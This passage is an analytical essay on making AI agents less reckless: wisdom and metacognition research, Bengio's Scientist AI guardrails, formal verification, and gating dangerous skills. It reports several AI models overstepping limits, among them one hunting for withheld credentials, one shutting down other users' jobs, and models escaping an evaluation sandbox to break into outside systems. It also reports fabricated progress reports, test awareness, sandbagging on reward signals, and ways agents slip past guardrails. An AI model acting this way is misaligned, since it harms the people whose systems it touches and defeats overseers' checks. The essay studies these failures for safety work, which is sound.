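Leong's essay was one of 90 entries in a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, run by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Rudolf Laine won the top prize. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarizes his argument that much of wisdom comes from *amortized optimization*, or solving a problem by applying past data and computation. A chess program uses amortized optimization when it has learned from millions of games which moves tend to win and picks one without searching, and *direct* optimization when it searches through thousands of continuations before each move. One of Laine's examples of amortized optimization is a 14-step method of making arrows that people refined over generations and that no one person could have invented.

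Language models are products of amortized optimization, so they should already have much of this kind of wisdom. An agent can follow the rule "never delete what you can't restore" without predicting anything, because people learned the rule from earlier disasters. But Laine argues that stored experience matters less when the world changes quickly, and no stored experience covers an unprecedented accident. For new problems, he suggests using AI to simulate a strategy's results, though he doubts that AI can easily correct a mistaken framing of the whole problem.

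David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, objected that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. He thinks wisdom depends more on reasoning that others can inspect. Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, another prize-winning entry, defines wisdom as good intuition and concludes that developers should not build it into early advanced AI. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so Delaney would prefer careful reasoners whose arguments people can check. This objection is strongest when an agent's intuition is to act. If an agent stops because a command resembles past disasters, but can't explain the resemblance, its user usually loses only some time.

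### First attempts to train and test it

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each from the perspectives of characters with different values. On ambivalent decisions, GPT-5 scored 24% and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show that some of the strongest models of their time could be poor at recognizing when a choice has no clear answer.

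The training method of Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, resembles the proposal to reward strategy and output together. Their model lists the facts it needs, writes a plan, goes back for missing facts if necessary, and answers. A larger model then helps to score the response:

$$R = \frac{k+r}{n} + a(1-0.3s) + c$$

The first term is the share of the *n* necessary facts that the model listed at the start (*k*) or recovered later (*r*). The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reasoning followed the plan. The value of *s* is 1 if the model bypassed its plan, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct; otherwise, each is 0.

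Across ten science and medical benchmarks, the method raised a small model's average from 64.6% to 67.6%, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 65.0%. On long-document tasks outside the training data, the model also became better at identifying the facts it needed and following its plan. However, because the formula adds its terms, a correct answer that uses none of the right facts and ignores the plan still earns a third of the maximum, whereas Johnson and colleagues would give it no credit. Most of the questions also had correct answers and no competing interests to balance, and Chen and colleagues left interactive agents for future work.

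The same training raised the model's scores on three recent mathematics competitions by 8 to 9 points, so it added raw capability. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar work on agents and finds that metacognitive additions generally help them complete more tasks and handle new situations. Neither finding shows whether such agents cause fewer accidents.

Knowing one's limits may not be enough, either. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), models can have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. A hospital agent with this fault might put its chance of being right at 60% and delete the scans anyway. Rewarding self-knowledge directly can also backfire. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) warns that a model could learn to always predict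 that it will perform poorly and then do so, which would make it look self-aware.

In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a test closer to what Johnson and colleagues describe. An AI gives advice over six stages as circumstances change. Three of the changes warrant reconsidering the advice, such as an audit that reveals a new risk, and two do not, such as a user becoming more insistent. The AI gets credit for holding firm only if its previous advice was sound. Constant caution also scores badly. In a worked example about releasing research data, a system that always advises withholding the data responds adequately to only one of the three important changes. The test could therefore detect an excessive bias toward inaction. Piran has not yet validated it, and it scores advice that nobody carries out, so an agent could pass and still act against its own advice.

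### A wiser agent with bad aims

Perspective seeking and scenario flexibility would also help an agent that wanted to deceive its overseers, because it could better predict what they would check. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and whether more wisdom would make this problem better or worse. They concede that trying to build wise AI would be riskier than halting all AI progress, but they think it is clearly preferable to the present course, in which capabilities advance rapidly without wise metacognition.

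*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines wisdom as the authority to question whether a goal is worth pursuing, so an agent that never questions its bad aims isn't wise. But this definition protects nobody if training produces agents that have the useful skills and don't question their goals. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that metacognition is only part of wisdom, and that most psychological models also include concern for others. Their training proposals concentrate on metacognition, so they could produce a skilled agent that lacks such concern.

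How serious this is depends on how likely an agent is to have bad aims. To use invented numbers, suppose a well-meaning agent causes expected damage of 10 and one with bad aims causes 1,000, and that metacognitive skills halve the damage from the well-meaning agent and triple the damage from the other. The skills then reduce expected damage only if the chance of bad aims is below about 0.25%. People who worry mainly about recklessness and people who worry mainly about hostile AI can therefore reasonably disagree about the same training method.

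The people who build AI can have bad aims too, or be careless. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024), Leong argues that wisdom would give responsible developers an advantage. Many researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence. Leong would rather aim for a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems, within one organization or several, repeatedly make each other wiser. He thinks reckless developers are less likely to value wisdom, would need some wisdom to get started, and might not know how to use it. If they did acquire it, they might recognize their own foolishness. He also suggests that fairly weak models might be enough for a wisdom explosion, since wise people aren't all brilliant, though he admits that OpenAI's o1, which improved by reasoning for longer, made this less likely.

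The essay is an outline, and its argument is strongest if wisdom has little commercial value. The results so far suggest that metacognition, at least, is commercially valuable. If metacognition helps agents finish more tasks, reckless companies will want it as much as careful ones.

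## The case for AI that predicts but does not act

Wisdom could also help an agent with bad aims, so some researchers would put the foresight in a separate system that has no aims and takes no actions, and use it to check what agents propose to do. Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the argument for wise machines, leads the best-known effort. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the design *Scientist AI*, after an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it.

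Bengio's group thinks an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give probabilities. The group worries mainly about AI that seeks power, but the same check on proposed actions should also work on a reckless agent, because it depends on what an action would cause, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

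### Explanations and probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. Its *world model* proposes theories, which are causal explanations of the data. Its *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate how probable one statement is, given another. A theory *T* gains weight if it is short and if it makes the observed data *D* likely:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)} \cdot P(D \mid T)$$

Here *ℓ* is the length of the theory in bits. To estimate the probability of harm *H* from an action *a*, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

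$$P(H \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D) \cdot P(H \mid a, T)$$

Averaging over theories protects against the kind of guess that the PocketOS agent made. Suppose the evidence gives a 90% chance that a block of storage holds only test data and a 10% chance that it also holds live data. A system that uses only the more likely theory will predict no harm from deleting the block. Averaging over both theories puts the chance of disaster at about 10%, which is more than enough reason to stop.

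Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the average. It could learn largely from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network, which can practice on endless simulated games. But as of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in specialized fields.

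### Setting the threshold

The guardrail considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them. With *C* as the threshold, it blocks the action when

$$P(H \mid a, D) > C$$

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 9,900 are routine and each have a 0.01% chance of causing an accident, 90 are unusual and each have a 1% chance, and 10 are dangerous and each have a 20% chance. An accident costs $100,000. Blocking an action costs $200 because someone has to review it. The predictor gets every probability right.

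| Threshold | Actions blocked | Cost of blocking | Expected damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| 0.2% | 100 | $20,000 | $99,000 | $119,000 |
| 5% | 10 | $2,000 | $189,000 | $191,000 |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | $389,000 | $389,000 |

The ideal threshold is the cost of blocking divided by the cost of an accident, which is 0.2% here. Setting it at 5% lets the unusual actions through and adds $72,000 in costs. Setting it at 0.005% costs five times as much as having no guardrail, so a company that set it this low would soon be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

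Even at the ideal threshold, the company should expect about one accident a month, because thousands of tiny risks add up. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, tested guardrails in a simple simulated game in which some choices could kill the player. A guardrail given the true probabilities nearly eliminated deaths when the threshold was low enough, but at a threshold of 10% the player often died. A guardrail that had to learn the probabilities showed the same pattern.

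Catastrophes make the threshold much harder to set. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the ideal threshold falls to 1 in 50 million, and nobody can check from experience whether a predictor is accurate for probabilities that small.

The group's more recent paper changes the rule. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withhold the answer when

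$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \geq \alpha$$

where logit *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A danger that exists anyway no longer counts against the answer. The rule is also very sensitive to small risks, since an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% counts for slightly more than one from 10% to 50%. Because many acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk, the paper defines a separate limit for the whole deployment.

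Comparing an action with inaction makes sense only if inaction is safe. Inaction is usually safe when the alternative is deleting something, but an agent that balances a power grid could do enormous damage by stopping. The paper acknowledges that such an agent needs a cautious default to fall back on.

An agent can also get past a guardrail by trying many plans, without intending to deceive it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a search for the best plan can favor plans whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk. Bengio's group also wants the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks,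 which means developers would have to build a powerful predictor before they could safely use a powerful agent.

### Training without creating aims

Bengio's group thinks current training can create aims in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs, can teach it to steer events toward whatever earns the reward.

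The developers would label the training data by source. If someone writes on a forum that a cloud provider keeps backups for a year, they would record who made the claim and when. The predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. It could then learn from what people write, including their lies and threats, without learning to imitate it.

To keep the predictor from steering events, the developers would use what the 2026 paper calls *consequence-invariant training*. The predictor's score would depend only on a fixed set of data, so nothing that happened after its release could change the score. Suppose that predicting a bank's collapse would cause the collapse. A model rewarded for each forecast that came true could increase its reward by predicting collapses. Scientist AI would gain nothing, because its training would be over before anyone saw the forecast. Developers also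 could not choose between two versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out after release, though they could record those outcomes as data for a later model.

Each question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the initial weighting of theories, so a well-trained predictor cannot choose between answers. The exception is contradictory questions, which the guardrail should reject. The predictor keeps no memory between questions in which it could store a plan. A theory that contains a hidden agenda has to be longer than the same theory without one, and each extra bit halves its initial weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

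The 2026 paper turns part of this reasoning into a theorem. Training starts from a random predictor, and the theorem limits the chance that it produces a dangerous one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors among the possible starting predictors at any given level of accuracy, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. It argues that dangerous predictors are rare because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training directly favors them. A critic who expects training to find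 such predictors can accept the theorem but reject the assumption that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small.

The theorem is less useful against recklessness than against deception, because it explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor with no hidden aims could still approve deleting a live database if it had never learned how the company's storage worked. To catch a reckless agent, the predictor has to be accurate about the systems the agent works on. The paper argues that accuracy improves with more computing power, but it gives no guarantee for a predictor of any particular size.

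### Proofs instead of estimates

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a related family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions, a *safety specification* states what must or must not happen, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but can leave out the rest, and it should overestimate the relevant effects where they are uncertain.

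Proofs are attractive mainly because they can be very hard to find and still easy to check. An untrusted AI could search for a proof, and a small, trusted program could check it. With Scientist AI, people have to trust the predictor's estimate, or at least the training that produced it.

But a proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model of PocketOS's systems had wrongly treated test and live storage as separate, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that the deletion was safe. Scientist AI would give some weight to the theory that they were connected. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a distribution over several world models, which makes the two approaches more similar.

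### Progress by late 2026

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has so far published more theory than working technology. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that labels data by source but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *Research* describes a newer version of the design, in which a creative generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. It also lists an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use some disturbances of this kind only during training, so a model might be able to tell that it is being trained. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components of Scientist AI at scale, so the complete system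 was evidently still some way off.

The Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA later canceled a competition to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple, who led the program, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

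The program's current director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The program has moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools that help AI write and check mathematical proofs about software and other systems. It is starting with cybersecurity and will finish at the end of 2027. One candidate demonstration is a firewall with a proof of its correctness. One precedent is a program by DARPA, the US defense research agency, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

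ARIA has therefore shifted its effort from checking agents to strengthening the systems around them. This may still limit accidents caused by reckless agents. If a storage service provably cannot erase live data without a delay, an agent with terrible judgment can't erase it in nine seconds. But Dalrymple also hopes AI companies will train new models on the tools, which would improve the models' formal reasoning, a raw capability.

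### A predictor in a loop

Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and concede that searching for plans likely to succeed could bring back the dangers of rewarding success.

Some critics see no real difference between predictors and agents. A commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another critique on the forum, argues that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the steps in the answer might include building an agent.

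Bengio's group replies that the goal would then be in the *scaffold*, the ordinary program that queries the predictor and acts on its answers. People can read and change a scaffold, whereas a goal that a network learned in training is spread over billions of numbers. The scaffold can also submit each step to the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a scaffold proposes a software patch and another layer allows it only if the predicted consequences stay within set limits. The paper also calls for independent verification and operational controls. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and said he could have explained this better.

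The reply works if whoever builds the scaffold includes the check. Someone in a hurry could leave it out and create a highly capable, reckless agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't prevent this, so they also call for laws and international treaties.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic. If depositors panic whenever a trusted forecast exceeds 50%, a published forecast of either 5% or 90% would be accurate, and a predictor that could choose between them would control how likely the bank is to fail.

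The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which gives an answer of 5%. A second copy of the predictor can then judge whether publishing that answer would do harm. The 2026 paper instead lets the scaffold search for forecasts that would remain accurate after publication and choose among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest chance of harm. Both methods make the choice openly in the scaffold.

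This problem is milder for a guardrail than for a public forecaster. The guardrail estimates what would happen if an agent carried out an action, and blocking the action doesn't make that estimate wrong.

### Deciding what counts as harm

A guardrail needs a definition of *H*, which the 2026 paper leaves to human designers. The paper admits that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". It argues that a rougher definition is enough, because the predictor is never trained to avoid *H* and so has no incentive to look for loopholes in the wording. An agent that keeps revising its plans until one passes the guardrail might still find a loophole. Considering several interpretations of *H* makes that harder, but also blocks more harmless actions.

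Ammann's plan faces the same difficulty with safety specifications. One example specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The program's interests also include ways for the people affected to deliberate over which outcomes and limits to choose.

A rough definition of harm would be enough for many reckless accidents. "Permanent loss of data that nobody asked to delete" covers both the PocketOS database and the law professor's lecture notes. But a guardrail that used only that definition would allow an action that published every customer's address, since no data would be lost. If a predictor only answers questions, someone else has to think to ask about such effects.

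## The case for holding back dangerous skills until judgment catches up

A guardrail has to recognize every harmful action an agent proposes. Developers can avoid some of that difficulty by withholding the means to do harm, since an agent that cannot delete storage does not need to understand what the storage holds. Gating builds on this idea. In its strict form, which would suit a strategy of advancing judgment first, developers release a destructive skill, tool or degree of autonomy only when tests show that the model's judgment is adequate to it.

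"Adequate" has to depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an agent will use a skill *N* times a year, a bad decision costs *L* on average, and the people at risk will accept expected damage of *B* a year. The agent is ready for the skill if the chance *p* of a bad decision satisfies

$$p \leq \frac{B}{N \cdot L}$$

Suppose an agent deletes files 100,000 times a year, and each wrong deletion costs $10,000. If its owner accepts $100,000 of damage a year, the agent can make at most one mistake in 10,000 deletions. On systems where a wrong deletion costs $1 million, the limit falls to one in a million. The rule would therefore let the agent clean up a test database long before it could work on a live one.

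### Conditions on safeguards

The rule follows naturally from Bostrom's principle of differential development, but company commitments tend to depend on safeguards instead of the model's judgment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right mitigations are in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding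 each step.

A company can meet such conditions by keeping criminals out, watching the model and restricting its tools, even if the model's judgment has not improved. These measures may prevent the harm, but they give the company no particular reason to work on judgment. The choice of condition also has legal consequences. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.

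On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

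OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. This measure is awkward for anyone who wants judgment to come first, because a model that understands consequences better will probably also predict text about them better. A limit on perplexity could therefore hold back foresight along with the skills it was meant to restrain.

### What opens the existing gates

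Some existing gates depend on the user, others on the safeguards, and a few on how the model itself behaves.

| Gate | What it holds back | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Advanced help with cybersecurity and biology | Anthropic has vetted the user |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
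| Anthropic's 24-hour check | Use as an agent on Anthropic's own systems | Testers find no acute problem in the model's behavior |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Use by staff, then by the public | The model and its safeguards pass a review |
| Nolla Health's pilot in Utah | Prescribing without a doctor's approval | The AI has handled a set number of patients |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, when it invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply to use Mythos.

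The two share a model, so they also share its judgment. The gate protects the public from users with bad intentions, but it does not protect well-meaning users from the model's mistakes. Anthropic found that the June model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The first partners to receive Mythos 5 were defending critical software infrastructure, so they had a lot to lose from an accident, though they are probably also better than most at supervising an agent.

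Anthropic tried something much closer to the gating rule with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had previously begun using new models as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company kept this model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. The testers replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for hidden abilities, and pressed the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), which it refused to do. The model sometimes fabricated steps it had not completed, but the team found no coherent bad aims and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on February 24, 2026.

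The worst behavior appeared only after the check. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed this. Its automated tester doesn't imitate very long working sessions well, the worst actions were too rare to show up in a small sample, and a one-day deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. The check also looked mainly for acute misalignment, such as a willingness to act against Anthropic from inside its systems, so a reckless agent can pass it.

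Anthropic's remaining reason is harder to address. A gate limits access to a few testers, who cannot reproduce the variety of work that hundreds of employees will give the model. A stricter gate therefore leaves the company with less evidence about whether to open it. Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more realistic tests. It decided separately not to release Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because of the model's hacking ability, though its scaling policy did not require this.

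OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, use by staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model that staff use for real work can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI tests its behavior beforehand, partly by replaying records of employees' coding sessions. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release. These reviews make each increase in access depend on evidence about the model, although a strong safeguard can still make up for weak judgment.

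A gate before release would not have prevented the accident that led to these reforms, because it happened during internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. By late September the company wanted a gate during training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use, as an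 aspiration.

The Utah pilot grants autonomy gradually. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical products. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot meets two requirements of the gating rule, because its evidence comes from real decisions and the short list limits the harm a bad one can do. However, reaching 100 or 500 patients is evidence of good judgment only if too many bad prescriptions would stop the AI from advancing.

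### Ways to withhold a skill

Telling a model not to use a skill leaves the skill available, so to withhold it reliably, a developer needs a barrier that works even when the model ignores its instructions. PocketOS told its agent not to run destructive commands, but the agent could still find a token that allowed them. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not provided, and in several cases obtained them.

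Access tiers give different users different models or tools. OpenAI, for example, offers its strongest cyberdefense and life-science abilities only to experts it has vetted, according to 日本時事新聞. Tiers leave the skill intact for users who qualify, so they work well when the danger comes from the user.

Fable 5 has classifiers, which are programs that monitor requests and responses for particular kinds of content. When one detects a restricted topic in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on cybersecurity tasks, and that the safeguard is extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

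Recklessness is harder to classify because it has no characteristic topic. The same command may erase a useless copy in one system and a live database in another. A classifier therefore has to estimate what the command will do in the particular system, which makes it a harm predictor with all the difficulties of Scientist AI's guardrail. OpenAI's coding tool already has roughly this kind of check, called Auto-Review, which returns potentially dangerous operations to the employee using the tool.

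Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the skill in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The filtered models learned far less about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after the main training.

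But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. An agent with internet access may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the data that remains.

Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent most reckless accidents. Dangerous biology is a specialized subject that most users never need, but deleting files and using credentials are part of ordinary programming. A model trained without any text about deletion would be very bad at programming. Models also learn from those texts why deletion is dangerous, so filtering them out could remove foresight along with the skill. Withholding permissions makes more sense here. The agent still knows how to delete a database, but the storage service blocks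 the deletion until a person approves it.

### How much a clean test proves

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to decide when the model has earned the skill. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of situations and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians commonly take the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

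$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a rate just under that, a million actions would lead to about 3,000 failures. The file-deleting agent described earlier needs a rate below one in 10,000, so it would have to pass 30,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake would raise that number to about 47,000. On the systems where a wrong deletion costs $1 million, the agent would need 3 million clean trials.

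The same formula applies to the pilot in Utah. If each patient gets one prescription, the error rate could still be almost 3% after 100 faultless prescriptions, and 0.6% after 500. Such rates may be tolerable for acne creams but would be alarming for insulin.

Developers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on hard cases. Suppose all of an agent's failures occur in the 1% of situations where a credential gives more access than expected, or where a test system is connected to a live one. If the agent completes 1,000 trials of those situations without a failure, its failure rate within them is probably below 0.3%, and its overall rate is probably below 0.003%, or 30 failures in a million actions. Testing random situations would take about a hundred times as many trials to show the same thing. But this method depends on testers knowing which situations are dangerous. If the agent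 also fails in situations they consider easy, the estimated overall rate is far too low.

They can also make early mistakes recoverable. If a storage service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, an agent can delete customers' data while engineers restore anything it should have kept. The company collects evidence from a much wider variety of work than any testing team could invent, which eases the conflict that Anthropic found between limiting access and learning about the model. This doesn't work for every skill, because nobody can take back a published password or a drug that a patient has swallowed.

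### Models that recognize a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. In June, Anthropic reported significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, which did not always say when it suspected a test.

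If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the developer learns nothing from those trials about how it behaves otherwise. If it suspected 29% of its tests, a run of 1,000 trials would contain 710 informative ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.4%. If it recognized 95% of them, only 50 trials would be informative and the limit would be about 6%. The loss could be greater still if the most dangerous scenarios were also the least believable, because the developer would then have the fewest informative trials for the most important decisions.

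Testers have some ways to address this. During the 24-hour check, Anthropic ran a version of its behavioral audit in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness. Replaying real requests also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring a model at work avoids artificial scenarios, but the model must already have some of the access that the gate is meant to withhold.

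Test awareness is a more serious problem for measuring restraint than for measuring foresight. An agent can hold back because it suspects it is being tested, but it cannot deliberately avoid a consequence it has not foreseen. Suspicion might still make an agent read documentation more carefully than usual, and so appear to have more foresight than it normally shows.

### Competitors and open-weight models

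A company that withholds skills may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an agent reached the internet from its training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If careful companies fall behind, reckless ones will build more of the world's agents.

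OpenAI proposes common rules for everyone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends combining collective action by laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Liability for accidents could also make holding back dangerous skills more attractive. A shared rule still needs an agreed test, and competitors would have good reason to argue for tests their own models already pass.

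A company acting alone can do more about recklessness than about misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that lacks restrictions, but accidents happen roughly in proportion to use. If four companies supply equal numbers of equally reckless agents and one of them withholds permission for destructive actions, accidents should fall by close to a quarter, as long as its customers don't switch. It is therefore important to withhold as little as possible, because a customer may accept a delay before permanent deletion but leave a company whose agent cannot edit files.

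Access tiers and classifiers offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These controls normally run on the developer's computers, so someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Filtering the training data still works because it changes what the model knows, and *Deep Ignorance* tested this approach with open-weight models in mind. For skills that nobody filters, controls work only until an open model catches up, which gives society that long to prepare. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities.

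Owners of the systems that agents act on can also set their own gates. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every agent that tries to delete storage there, whether its model is open or closed and whether its developer tested its judgment. A bank can require a person's approval for large transfers, and a laboratory can require it before a machine makes a new organism. Owners can set these gates without the cooperation of any AI company, but they need to foresee which of their own services an agent might misuse by accident.

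## The case that better foresight is simply more capability

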